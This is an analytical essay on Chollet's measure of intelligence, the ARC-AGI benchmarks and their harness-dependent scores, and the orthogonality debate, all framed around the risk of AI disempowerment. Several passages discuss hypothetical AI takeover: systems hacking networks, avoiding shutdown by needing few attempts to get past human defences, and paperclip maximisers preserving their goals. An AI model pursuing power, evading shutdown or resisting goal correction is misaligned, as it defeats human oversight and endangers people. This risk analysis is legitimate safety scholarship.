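In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree that human intelligence is specialised but object to calling its scope "general". Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, is weak beside a good chess program and looks strong only because other people are weaker. They would measure how fast a system adapts to any important task, including tasks that people cannot do. They report a reply from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a brain could learn anything computable with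 enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The choice of scope matters for disempowerment, though whether people count as "general" matters little. A scope limited to tasks people can do covers much of what a bid for power would require, because people built the banks, armies and computer networks that a system would have to control. It would leave out any advantage from doing something no person can do, such as reading every message on a national telephone network in a day. Chollet's definition allows a different scope, since the user assigns a value to each task. But if the user assigned values by how much each task helps in gaining power, the measure would depend on a list like Carlsmith's, as would a reweighted version of universal intelligence.

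### The system and the program it produces

Chollet's formal account separates two things that people usually call "the AI". The *intelligent system* learns, and it produces a *skill program*, which performs the task. In one of his examples, the algorithm that builds and trains a neural network to play a game is the intelligent system, and the trained network is the skill program. Training repeats these steps:

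1. The task presents a situation, such as a position in a game.
2. The system writes a skill program without having seen that situation.
3. The skill program responds, for example by making a move.
4. The task scores the response and sends back feedback, which may be partial or late.
5. The system updates itself in the light of the situation, the response and the feedback.

When training ends, the system writes a final skill program, which is then evaluated on new situations. The system can no longer rewrite the program, but the program may have a working memory, so it can keep track of a long game. The program's skill is its total score in the evaluation, averaged over all the ways the evaluation might go.

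Chollet's evaluation only records how much skill the system had produced by a certain moment. He warns against thinking of it as an exam, because a child taking an exam is still thinking and may learn from the questions. In his terms, the exam is further training without feedback.

### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

To measure how much a system had to work with, Chollet uses a relative form of Kolmogorov complexity. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it already has y. Let S be the shortest skill program that performs the task well enough, and let A be the intelligent system before training. The system's *priors* are the share of S that A already supplies:

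P = [K(S) − K(S | A)] / K(S)

If S takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 900 bits given A, then P is 0.1. Only relevant knowledge counts toward P, so a chess learner that also contains a thousand recipes has almost the same P for chess as one that contains none.

*Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. With Aₜ for the system at step t, it is

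E = [1 / K(S)] × Σ [K(S | Aₜ) − K(S | Aₜ, dataₜ)], summed over every step t

Noise and repetition of what the system has already learned add nothing to this sum. Slow learners build up more experience because information they failed to absorb still counts as new when they see it again. If one system learns all it needs in ten steps and another needs 100 steps of the same training, Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the first and 100 for the second.

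*Generalisation difficulty* measures how much the evaluation differs from the training. Let R be the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Then

GD = K(S | R, A) / K(S)

GD is the share of the solution that R and the original system together leave unexplained. (Chollet describes it in words as the share they explain, but his formula gives the unexplained share, which is plainly what his argument requires.) If R also performs well enough in the evaluation, GD is practically zero, because the system did not need to generalise.

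In Chollet's example, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if above zero". The test point is −0.1, whose label is "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Similarly, a ten-year-old who had learned only how to get the most sweets would be badly prepared for adult life. Chollet concludes that the simplest behaviour that worked in the past may discard information needed later.

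Which method generalises better depends on the task, as expected from the No Free Lunch theorem. In this example the stored points do better, which seems to conflict directly with Legg and Hutter's sensible agent, because that agent relies on Occam's razor. If the label of −0.1 had been "false", the simple rule would have been right and the stored points would have given the wrong answer.

### The formula

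Chollet defines a system's intelligence over a scope as

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

where ω is the value placed on the task, θ is the level of skill required, and p(C) is the probability of a particular course of training, C. The inner sum covers only the courses of training in which the system reaches the required level. If it reaches that level half the time and everything else is equal, it gets half the credit. In words, each task contributes value times skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

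Suppose two systems always reach the same skill at the same task, and set the value and the skill at 1. One starts with little relevant knowledge and learns the task, while developers have prepared the other almost completely.

| System | Priors, P | Experience, E | Generalisation difficulty, GD | Contribution, GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Prepared system | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

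The learner scores more than 28 times as much as the prepared system, although no one could tell them apart by watching them perform. Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The learner had 400 bits of relevant information and lacked 600, while the prepared system had 950 and lacked 50. The length of the solution cancels out of the formula, which leaves 600/400 for the learner and 50/950 for the prepared system.

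A learner can solve a task even if it is missing 600 bits of the shortest solution, because it can assemble a longer program from what it has. The program with the stored points is one such program.

A system that can do a task from the start cannot earn much for it, and this follows from the definitions. Any program that prints S from A alone can also print S when it has both R and A, because it can ignore R. It needs only a few extra bits, c, to do so:

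K(S | R, A) ≤ K(S | A) + c

Dividing by K(S) gives GD on the left. On the right, K(S | A) / K(S) is the share of the solution that the system does not supply, which is 1 − P. Therefore

GD ≤ 1 − P + c / K(S)

For a long solution the last term is negligible. A system with P = 0.9 then has a GD of at most about 0.1, so its contribution cannot exceed 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, even if it needs no experience. With P = 0.99 the limit is about 0.01. Playing better does not help much, because the limit comes from what the system knew beforehand. Chollet intends this result because he thinks intelligence must involve learning and adaptation.

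### Problems with the mathematics

In *On a measure of intelligence*, a commentary written as a conversation, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the formal version unconvincing. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems about it. His main objection is that generalisation difficulty (GD) depends heavily on the programming language used to define complexity. If a solution has a complexity of 100 bits and one bit is missing after training, GD is 1/100, or almost zero. In a language where every complexity is a million bits higher, GD for the same task is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1.

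In the worked example, the extra million bits cancel out of priors and experience, because those are differences between complexities, but they remain in the missing bits. The learner's contribution becomes 1,000,600/400, or about 2,500, and the prepared system's becomes 1,000,050/950, or about 1,050. Almost all of each figure now comes from the choice of language, and the learner's lead has shrunk from 28 times to less than 2.5 times. In other cases the order would reverse.

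The student in Gurevich's dialogue suggests choosing one language carefully and keeping to it. Gurevich accepts this in principle, but adds that no computable function can even stay within a fixed distance of Kolmogorov complexity. He does not think this ruins Chollet's approach, which in his view never really depended on the mathematics. Chollet also admits that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing systems with similar priors by setting them the same tasks and standard and seeing which needs less experience.

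Researchers can control difficulty more exactly in small artificial worlds. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) builds tasks by combining rules, and sets their difficulty by choosing how many rules, and which ones, to leave out of training. Three of its four difficulty levels test only local generalisation, and it describes the fourth as a small step towards broad generalisation. Nobody can list the rules of a contest for political power and choose which ones to leave out, so this method would not produce a score for such a contest.

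### Low scores and high danger

Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant what he thought of Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that Chollet does have a model, but asked "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" In an argument about disempowerment, that phenomenon would have to be something like the ability to take and keep power.

A system can have that ability and a low score. If developers train a system on every common kind of network until it can break into almost any of them, it starts with most of the solution already in place. By the bound above, its score for hacking is almost zero, and its score for other tasks may be zero if it cannot learn them. Its break-ins still do as much damage as those of a system with a high score. Carlsmith's conditions do not require learning after deployment either, so a system can be dangerous without a high score.

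*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar case against the definition itself. It describes a language model that reliably gives correct answers on some subject and is then frozen, so that it can no longer learn. The paper still counts the model as intelligent in that subject and treats the speed of learning as a separate dimension.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC benchmarks. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers. The report describes this dependence on knowledge as a serious limit compared with people, but it also predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. If that is right, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could advance far with systems that learn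 much less efficiently than people do.

A system's score can even fall as it becomes more dangerous. Before the quick learner imagined at the outset studies hacking, it has low priors for the task and could earn a high score. A month later it is an expert. If it is tested again, it already has the solution, so it earns almost nothing for hacking. Its scores for tasks it has not yet learned may stay high, but an evaluator who looked only at the tasks that confer power would see a decline.

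*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that existing systems with similar skill, measured by accuracy on the ARC puzzles, differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. This is only a rough illustration of Chollet's idea, because the paper measures efficiency by cost and his formula uses information. A user who saw only the answers would learn little about either kind of efficiency.

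### High scores without danger

A high score does not imply danger either. Chollet's measure, like any measure of ability, leaves out the opportunity to act, so a superb learner on a sealed computer could score high and be harmless. It also leaves out what the system is trying to do.

Chollet assumes that the system tries to produce skilful programs, and explicitly does not model why. The system never chooses its own task. AIXI pursues a reward, so Cohen can argue about where that pursuit would lead. In Chollet's setup, feedback only gives the system information, so nothing follows about whether it would seek power. Aguilera Briones observes that the definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. The newer *ARC-AGI-3* report does count goal-setting as part of intelligence, but its tests require a system to work out how to win an unfamiliar game, not to have goals outside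 the game.

To keep the mathematics simple, Chollet also assumes that nothing carries over between tasks, so the system starts each one with only its built-in knowledge. He says the definition could be extended to systems that keep learning, as people do. *Continual-ARC* (2026) turns the ARC puzzles into a long stream of tasks to test whether a system retains a skill until it next meets a similar task, and whether experience helps with tasks it has never met.

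Many stories about AI taking control depend on the AI accumulating skills. Bostrom's seed AI uses its skill at AI research to acquire social skills, and then uses both. A system that learned very well but forgot everything between tasks could not do that. It might learn to break into a network on Monday, then have to relearn this on Tuesday before it could learn how to keep its access.

### When practice is limited

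The best reason to care about efficiency is that people would resist a bid for power. Developers can train a system on known networks, security rules and ways of persuading people, but not on humanity's response to a real takeover attempt, because nobody has ever seen one.

Failed attempts can also get a system shut down. Suppose that each attempt to get past a new defence carries a 1% chance that people notice and shut the system down for good. A system that needs ten attempts has about a 90% chance of getting through them unnoticed, while one that needs 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Both might reach the same skill in a safe training environment, but only the efficient one is likely to avoid being shut down long enough to use it. Chollet mentions "risk efficiency", the ability to learn without taking dangerous steps, as a possible addition to his formula, and suggests that efficiency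 with information is often a proxy for it.

A sceptic can reply that a system need not practise in the real world. It might rehearse in a simulation, or a million copies might practise separately and share what they learn. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can have a model invent new tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until training covers a field so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt.

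This reply works better for tasks where each answer can be checked reliably, because the method requires such a check. An attempt to break into a simulated network can be checked, since the system either gets in or does not. There is no comparable check for a plan to win over a government or to survive a hostile reaction from several countries at once, because a simulation would be only as good as the knowledge of people that went into it. Efficient learning therefore matters less for a premise about hacking than for one about strategy or politics. Even in strategy and politics, a system with a very good model of people might foresee their responses and have little left to learn.

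### What counts as the system

It is unclear whether the formula should measure a large language model or the process that trains it. One could treat the training process as the intelligent system and the finished model as its product, which fits Chollet's example of the game-playing network. But the finished model can also learn a new task from a few examples in a conversation, or write a program to do it, so it too is an intelligent system.

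What a model learned from its training text counts as priors if the system is the finished model, and as experience if the system is the whole training process. The formula adds priors and experience together, so the training counts towards the total either way. The total is, if anything, larger for the whole process, because slow learning adds to experience. The choice of system has a larger effect on generalisation difficulty (GD). The finished model already contains much of the solution to many tasks, while an untrained network contains almost none, so the same task can have a much higher GD for the untrained network.

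Chollet makes a similar distinction for generalisation. *System-centric* generalisation concerns situations that are new to the system, and *developer-aware* generalisation concerns situations that are new to its developers as well. If an engineer studies a set of puzzles and writes a program with rules for solving them, the puzzles are new to the program but not to the engineer. Chollet notes that the two kinds become the same if one counts the developers as part of the system.

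Whether to assess the model alone or the whole development process, including the engineers, depends on the threat. To keep a deployed model out of a hospital's computers, defenders need to know how well it adapts without retraining. Concerns about what a company will be able to build next year call for assessing the whole process.

That process can be very inefficient and still be fast. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games, far more than any human could, but its training took much less time than that. Chollet's formula counts information but not time, though he lists time as another resource that one might include. If many copies can practise at once, a poor learner by his measure could acquire a dangerous skill before people had prepared for it.

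### From information to actions

The definition has changed little since 2019. ARC Prize still repeats its original wording, and *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Chollet stresses that fluid intelligence is a matter of degree. He says that a system that passes the first ARC benchmark has some, but that passing is weak evidence of how much.

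The measure of efficiency has changed more. The new report measures it only by the number of actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar game, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates with learning efficiency. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking between moves does not. The number of actions corresponds roughly to experience, E, in the formula, but it is not adjusted for priors. The foundation tries to control for priors by designing games that require only very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object. If a system nevertheless already had most of the solution, it would score well on the number of actions but badly on the original formula.

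This gives up part of what Chollet argued for in 2019 as a measure of intelligence, but it is probably a better measure of danger. People trying to regain control of a system need to know how many attempts it will take to get past them, regardless of whether its knowledge came from developers, old training data or a recent inference. The learner and the prepared system in the worked example would be equally threatening if each needed five attempts.

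At least one current system has overtaken people on this narrower measure. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when it had access to memory features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is far more open-ended. The definition requires human efficiency in learning every skill that people can learn, and these games cover only a small part of those skills.

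## What the ARC benchmarks measure and what their scores show

Chollet published the first ARC benchmark in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence. That benchmark and its two successors consist of tasks that should be new to both the system and its developers, and that people can solve without special knowledge. The best scores on all three have risen from very low to near the maximum, and researchers disagree about why.

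### Puzzles on a grid

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes a task in which the solver has to draw cyan diamonds around red line segments, using each segment as an axis of symmetry. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell has to be right.

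ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its rules involve several steps, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. A task might require sliding every shape down until it lands on something, then recolouring it to match what it landed on. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. Panels of people solved every ARC-AGI-2 task between them, but the average participant scored 60%.

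### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. In one game, one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a small picture shown in the corner.

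The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that the games would require only basic knowledge. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

### Scoring by actions

Suppose a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and an AI system needs a. The system's score for the level is

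level score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

If h is 10, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result. To find h, the designers rank everyone who finished the level and use the number of actions taken by roughly the middle person, such as the third-best of five. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system's score for the game cannot exceed the combined share of the levels it completes.

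An agent that matched people on the first level of every such game but never finished a second level would score 6.7%. An agent that finished every level but took twice as many actions as people did would score 25%. Most people would not score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

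*ARC-AGI-3* discusses measuring data, time, computing power and risk separately, but uses the number of actions to stand for all four. Each action shows the player a new state of the game, so counting actions roughly counts data. An action can also lose the player a life or some progress, so a player who needs fewer actions takes fewer risks. Blindly trying everything scores badly. A single number also allows a direct comparison with people, whose brains do not use billable computing power.

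The disadvantage is that a system could spend an hour thinking about each move without losing a point, even though real opponents would use that hour. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by reporting each run's cost in dollars alongside its score.

### What the tests control

In Chollet's formula, intelligence increases with skill and generalisation difficulty, and is divided by prior knowledge plus experience. The ARC benchmarks limit experience of each task by allowing only a few examples or a first attempt at a game. They also limit the knowledge each task requires, and private test sets make it hard for developers to supply the answers in advance.

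ARC scores don't measure how much a model already knows. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or saying which colours the digits stood for. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark does. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

Generalisation difficulty cannot be calculated either, for a similar reason: it would require knowing both what the model had learned and the shortest solution to the task. The ARC-AGI-3 designers used a loosely related measure to check that their games differed. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This measure compares the games with each other, whereas Chollet's term compares a task with a system's training.

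The designers also changed the balance of public and private tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Half of the private games are "semi-private" and are used to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other half are for the competition, where ARC Prize can guard them more closely.

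### The record

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 entrants began adjusting their models to each puzzle's examples before answering, and the best score rose to 53.5%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-preview passed 75% that December. By February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% at $7.17 per task, compared with about $4,500 per task for OpenAI's o3.

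On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. The winning team in that year's competition reached 24% on the private tasks, at a cost of $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on the public leaderboard at $13.62 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90% by July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative report in their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), that they won the 2026 competition with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet connection. Three other teams passed 85%.

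ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, sends its moves to the game and determines how much of the history the model can see. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model has to write notes for itself. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its maker's methods for keeping earlier reasoning and summarising long histories. The table gives selected official results from 2026. The December results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the announcement.

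| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two September runs cost $26,098 and $18,817, and the cheaper run scored higher. That run cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

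### How much the harness contributed

In July OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time from a history of its moves and some short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. OpenAI reran the model, keeping its reasoning and summarising the old history. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

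The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, but these are different sets of games. With the original harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held for the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score.

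Chollet replied that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" were not allowed, but that general settings available to all of a company's customers were fair. An earlier experiment supports this distinction, since harnesses built on people's knowledge of some games did not reliably help with others. Researchers designed the harnesses after studying three public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

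Keeping a model's reasoning is different, because it gives the model no information about the game that it has not worked out itself. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody considers this outside help. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers could not use Astra's adapter. This is a good reason not to rank companies by their adapter scores, but the 99.9% score still better reflects what Astra can do with the memory its maker designed for it.

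The effect is still large. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated the complete system. But the adapter cannot explain why the best score in the Standard harness rose from 0.50% in March to 81.2% in December.

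### Preparation or better learning

Developers can raise a model's score by training it on puzzles it has invented and solved itself. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this has happened with the first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. The winners of the 2025 competition used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to score 24%.

Scores have also fallen sharply whenever the tasks changed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. If the first score had measured a general ability to learn new tasks, one might have expected higher scores on the later two. But preparation for the earlier versions may not explain the whole drop, because ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration, which the puzzles in the first two do not, and its scoring heavily penalizes inefficiency.

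The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. In a paint game, Opus 4.7 discovered by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another poured, but it never combined the two facts. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. These look like failures to understand an unfamiliar situation, but a harness that deletes the model's reasoning after each move would also make it harder to connect two discoveries or abandon a bad guess.

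Astra's record on the same kind of game is the best evidence that learning ability has improved. It wrote itself a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were and which actions had to happen in what order. With the adapter, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, which counts only people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, but found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president Greg Kamradt calls the result "a meaningful step change".

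Preparation could still have contributed, because even though the private games are unlike the public ones, a developer could invent thousands of games in the same format and train a model on them. Teams that targeted the benchmark directly did very well with modest resources. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs led the ARC-AGI-3 competition in June with a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python code. By December the team had won with 72.56%, higher than Astra's September score in the Standard harness, though on a different private set.

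A high score could therefore come from a general ability to learn or from careful preparation for this kind of game. I think Astra's results show a real improvement, because preparing for the format would not by itself reveal the rules of a private game. We don't know how much of the improvement would carry over to a very different setting. A benchmark that tested the same abilities in a different format could help answer this. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will also test whether systems can create new ideas. A low score there would not show that earlier scores came from preparation, because it could reflect the new requirement.

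### ARC scores and other abilities

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize had said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it maintained that position after Astra's result. The benchmarks are meant to expose the remaining gap between AI and people, so their designers look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for current systems. A low score on a new version shows that such tasks exist but gives little indication of how many there are. Once a system scores highly, the designers have to look for different tasks.

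*ARC-AGI-3* claims that the earlier benchmarks had predictive power. ARC-AGI-1 signalled the arrival of models that reason before answering, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose as AI coding tools became widely useful. This is suggestive, but many abilities improved during the same period, so almost any benchmark with rising scores would fit the pattern.

Outside the large commercial models, the connection is weak. The Tiny Recursive Model, a neural network with only seven million adjustable numbers, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without a neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $0.000035 per task. That is over four times o3's early score, though on a different set of tasks. Neither program can hold a conversation or write software, as o3 can. But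 Case and Danger also adapted their method to rediscover equations from scientific and business data, so parts of it are useful beyond puzzles.

Low scores can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 after it had, by OpenAI's account, already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on games in which it had to discover the goal for itself, but the blogger Zvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its users want. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a reason to doubt that skill at inferring the goal of a small game carries over to understanding people.

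A better test of ARC's predictive value would compare many models released at about the same time, so that general progress could not produce the correlation. It would also need to measure the skill one wants to predict, which for a warning about disempowerment means tasks such as hacking and persuasion. These involve opponents and consequences that the ARC games leave out.

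## Whether the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Even a perfect measure of intelligence would be of little use to an argument that gave the word two meanings. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find this fault in the best-known argument about superintelligence. They reconstruct it from two premises:

- The *singularity claim*: people may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
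- The *orthogonality thesis*: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion of the standard argument is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is named after the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't limit its position along the other. In the stock example, a superintelligence wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into them, including people. Making paperclips is its *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake, while getting steel is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues as a means.

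Bostrom's own wording is slightly weaker, since he says that in principle a system with "more or less any" level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon take "more or less" to exclude only paradoxical cases, such as a machine whose goal is to become less intelligent.

### The dilemma

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that these readings use "intelligence" in different senses. The singularity claim concerns *general intelligence*, the kind people have, because Bostrom's superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds ours in virtually every domain. When he defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean *instrumental intelligence*, the skill of finding means to a given goal without questioning it. Legg and Hutter's definition fits this second sense, and so does AIXI, which cannot revise its reward.

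An argument is invalid if a word changes its meaning between the premises. For example, every bank lends money and every river has a bank, but it does not follow that every river has a lender. Pointing out that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence does not solve this problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of a superintelligence's abilities, and the rest might still limit its goals.

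The obvious remedy is to use one sense throughout, such as general intelligence. But someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. An intellect far better than ours in every domain should be able to do the same, so it is hard to see why it would keep pursuing paperclips. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that such a system could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the change. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

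Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than people do and threatens nobody, because it takes only the board into account. Müller and Cannon call what a system treats as relevant to its problem its *frame*. To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to widen its frame to include electricity, computers and people. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, imagined a chess computer that does this and calculates that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would improve its play. Müller and Cannon object that widening the frame is a mark of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

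They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders and stay alive, and his problem hardly changes. The general has to keep rethinking what the problem is as the battle shifts, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. On this view, an AI system that could threaten humanity would need the general's kind of intelligence, which would also let it reconsider its goals.

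The comparison supports only part of this. A general who gives up a battle has dropped an instrumental goal because she still wants to win the war. She has widened her frame a great deal without asking whether her side ought to win.

### The Go player's thoughts

Müller and Cannon illustrate the objection with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved AlphaGo. They list four thoughts that the standard argument supposedly allows it to have and ten that the argument supposedly rules out. The table gives all four and some of the ten.

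| Supposedly open to the system | Supposedly closed to it |
|---|---|
| It can win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery |
| It cannot win if someone turns it off | It is responsible for its actions |
| Its chances improve the more it dominates the world | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights |
| It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal |

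The other six closed thoughts are that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that stabbing people hurts them and is best avoided, that some things matter more than winning at Go, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, that some goals are better than others, and that more overall utility is better than less. Müller and Cannon find the line between the lists arbitrary. If the system can work out that a power cut is relevant to its game, they see no reason why it could not also recognize that its choice of goal is relevant.

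Müller and Cannon consider two ways of defending the line. One is relativism, on which no goal is better than any other, so the system has nothing to discover by reflecting. But people who warn about AI do not usually state or defend this assumption, and it would make extinction a "risk" only relative to their own values. The other is to suppose that the system could know what is right without wanting to do it. Müller and Cannon doubt that this is clearly possible and think it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

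They conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound argument from superintelligence to existential risk, and they allow that they may have missed one. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do catastrophic damage through bad design or misuse.

### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström replied within months, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He begins with four ways a superintelligence might fail to adopt better goals. He rules out that it would be unable to reflect, because ethics is one of the domains in which it exceeds people. He also rules out that it would revise its goals but not act on them, because by a system's "goal" he means whatever its actions aim at. The remaining possibilities are that it would seldom reflect on its final goal, or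 would reflect and keep it.

Häggström does not know how often the AI would reflect, but suspects that this depends on its design. The timing could matter a great deal, because a paperclip maximiser that changed its mind after a century of work might do so too late to benefit anyone.

His main argument is about what happens when the system does reflect. Suppose it considers giving up paperclips and preserving ecosystems instead. It has not yet changed its goal, so it would compare the two options by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it would nearly always keep the goal it has. Writers on AI call this tendency *goal integrity*.

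The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not apply a more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

In unusual cases, a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI captures it, reads its code and demands that it adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees because that produces more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss such goal changes in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They distinguish a strong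 form of the orthogonality thesis, in which nearly any level of intelligence and goal can go together in every environment, from a weak form, in which each pair can go together in at least some environment. The captured maximiser is a problem only for the strong form.

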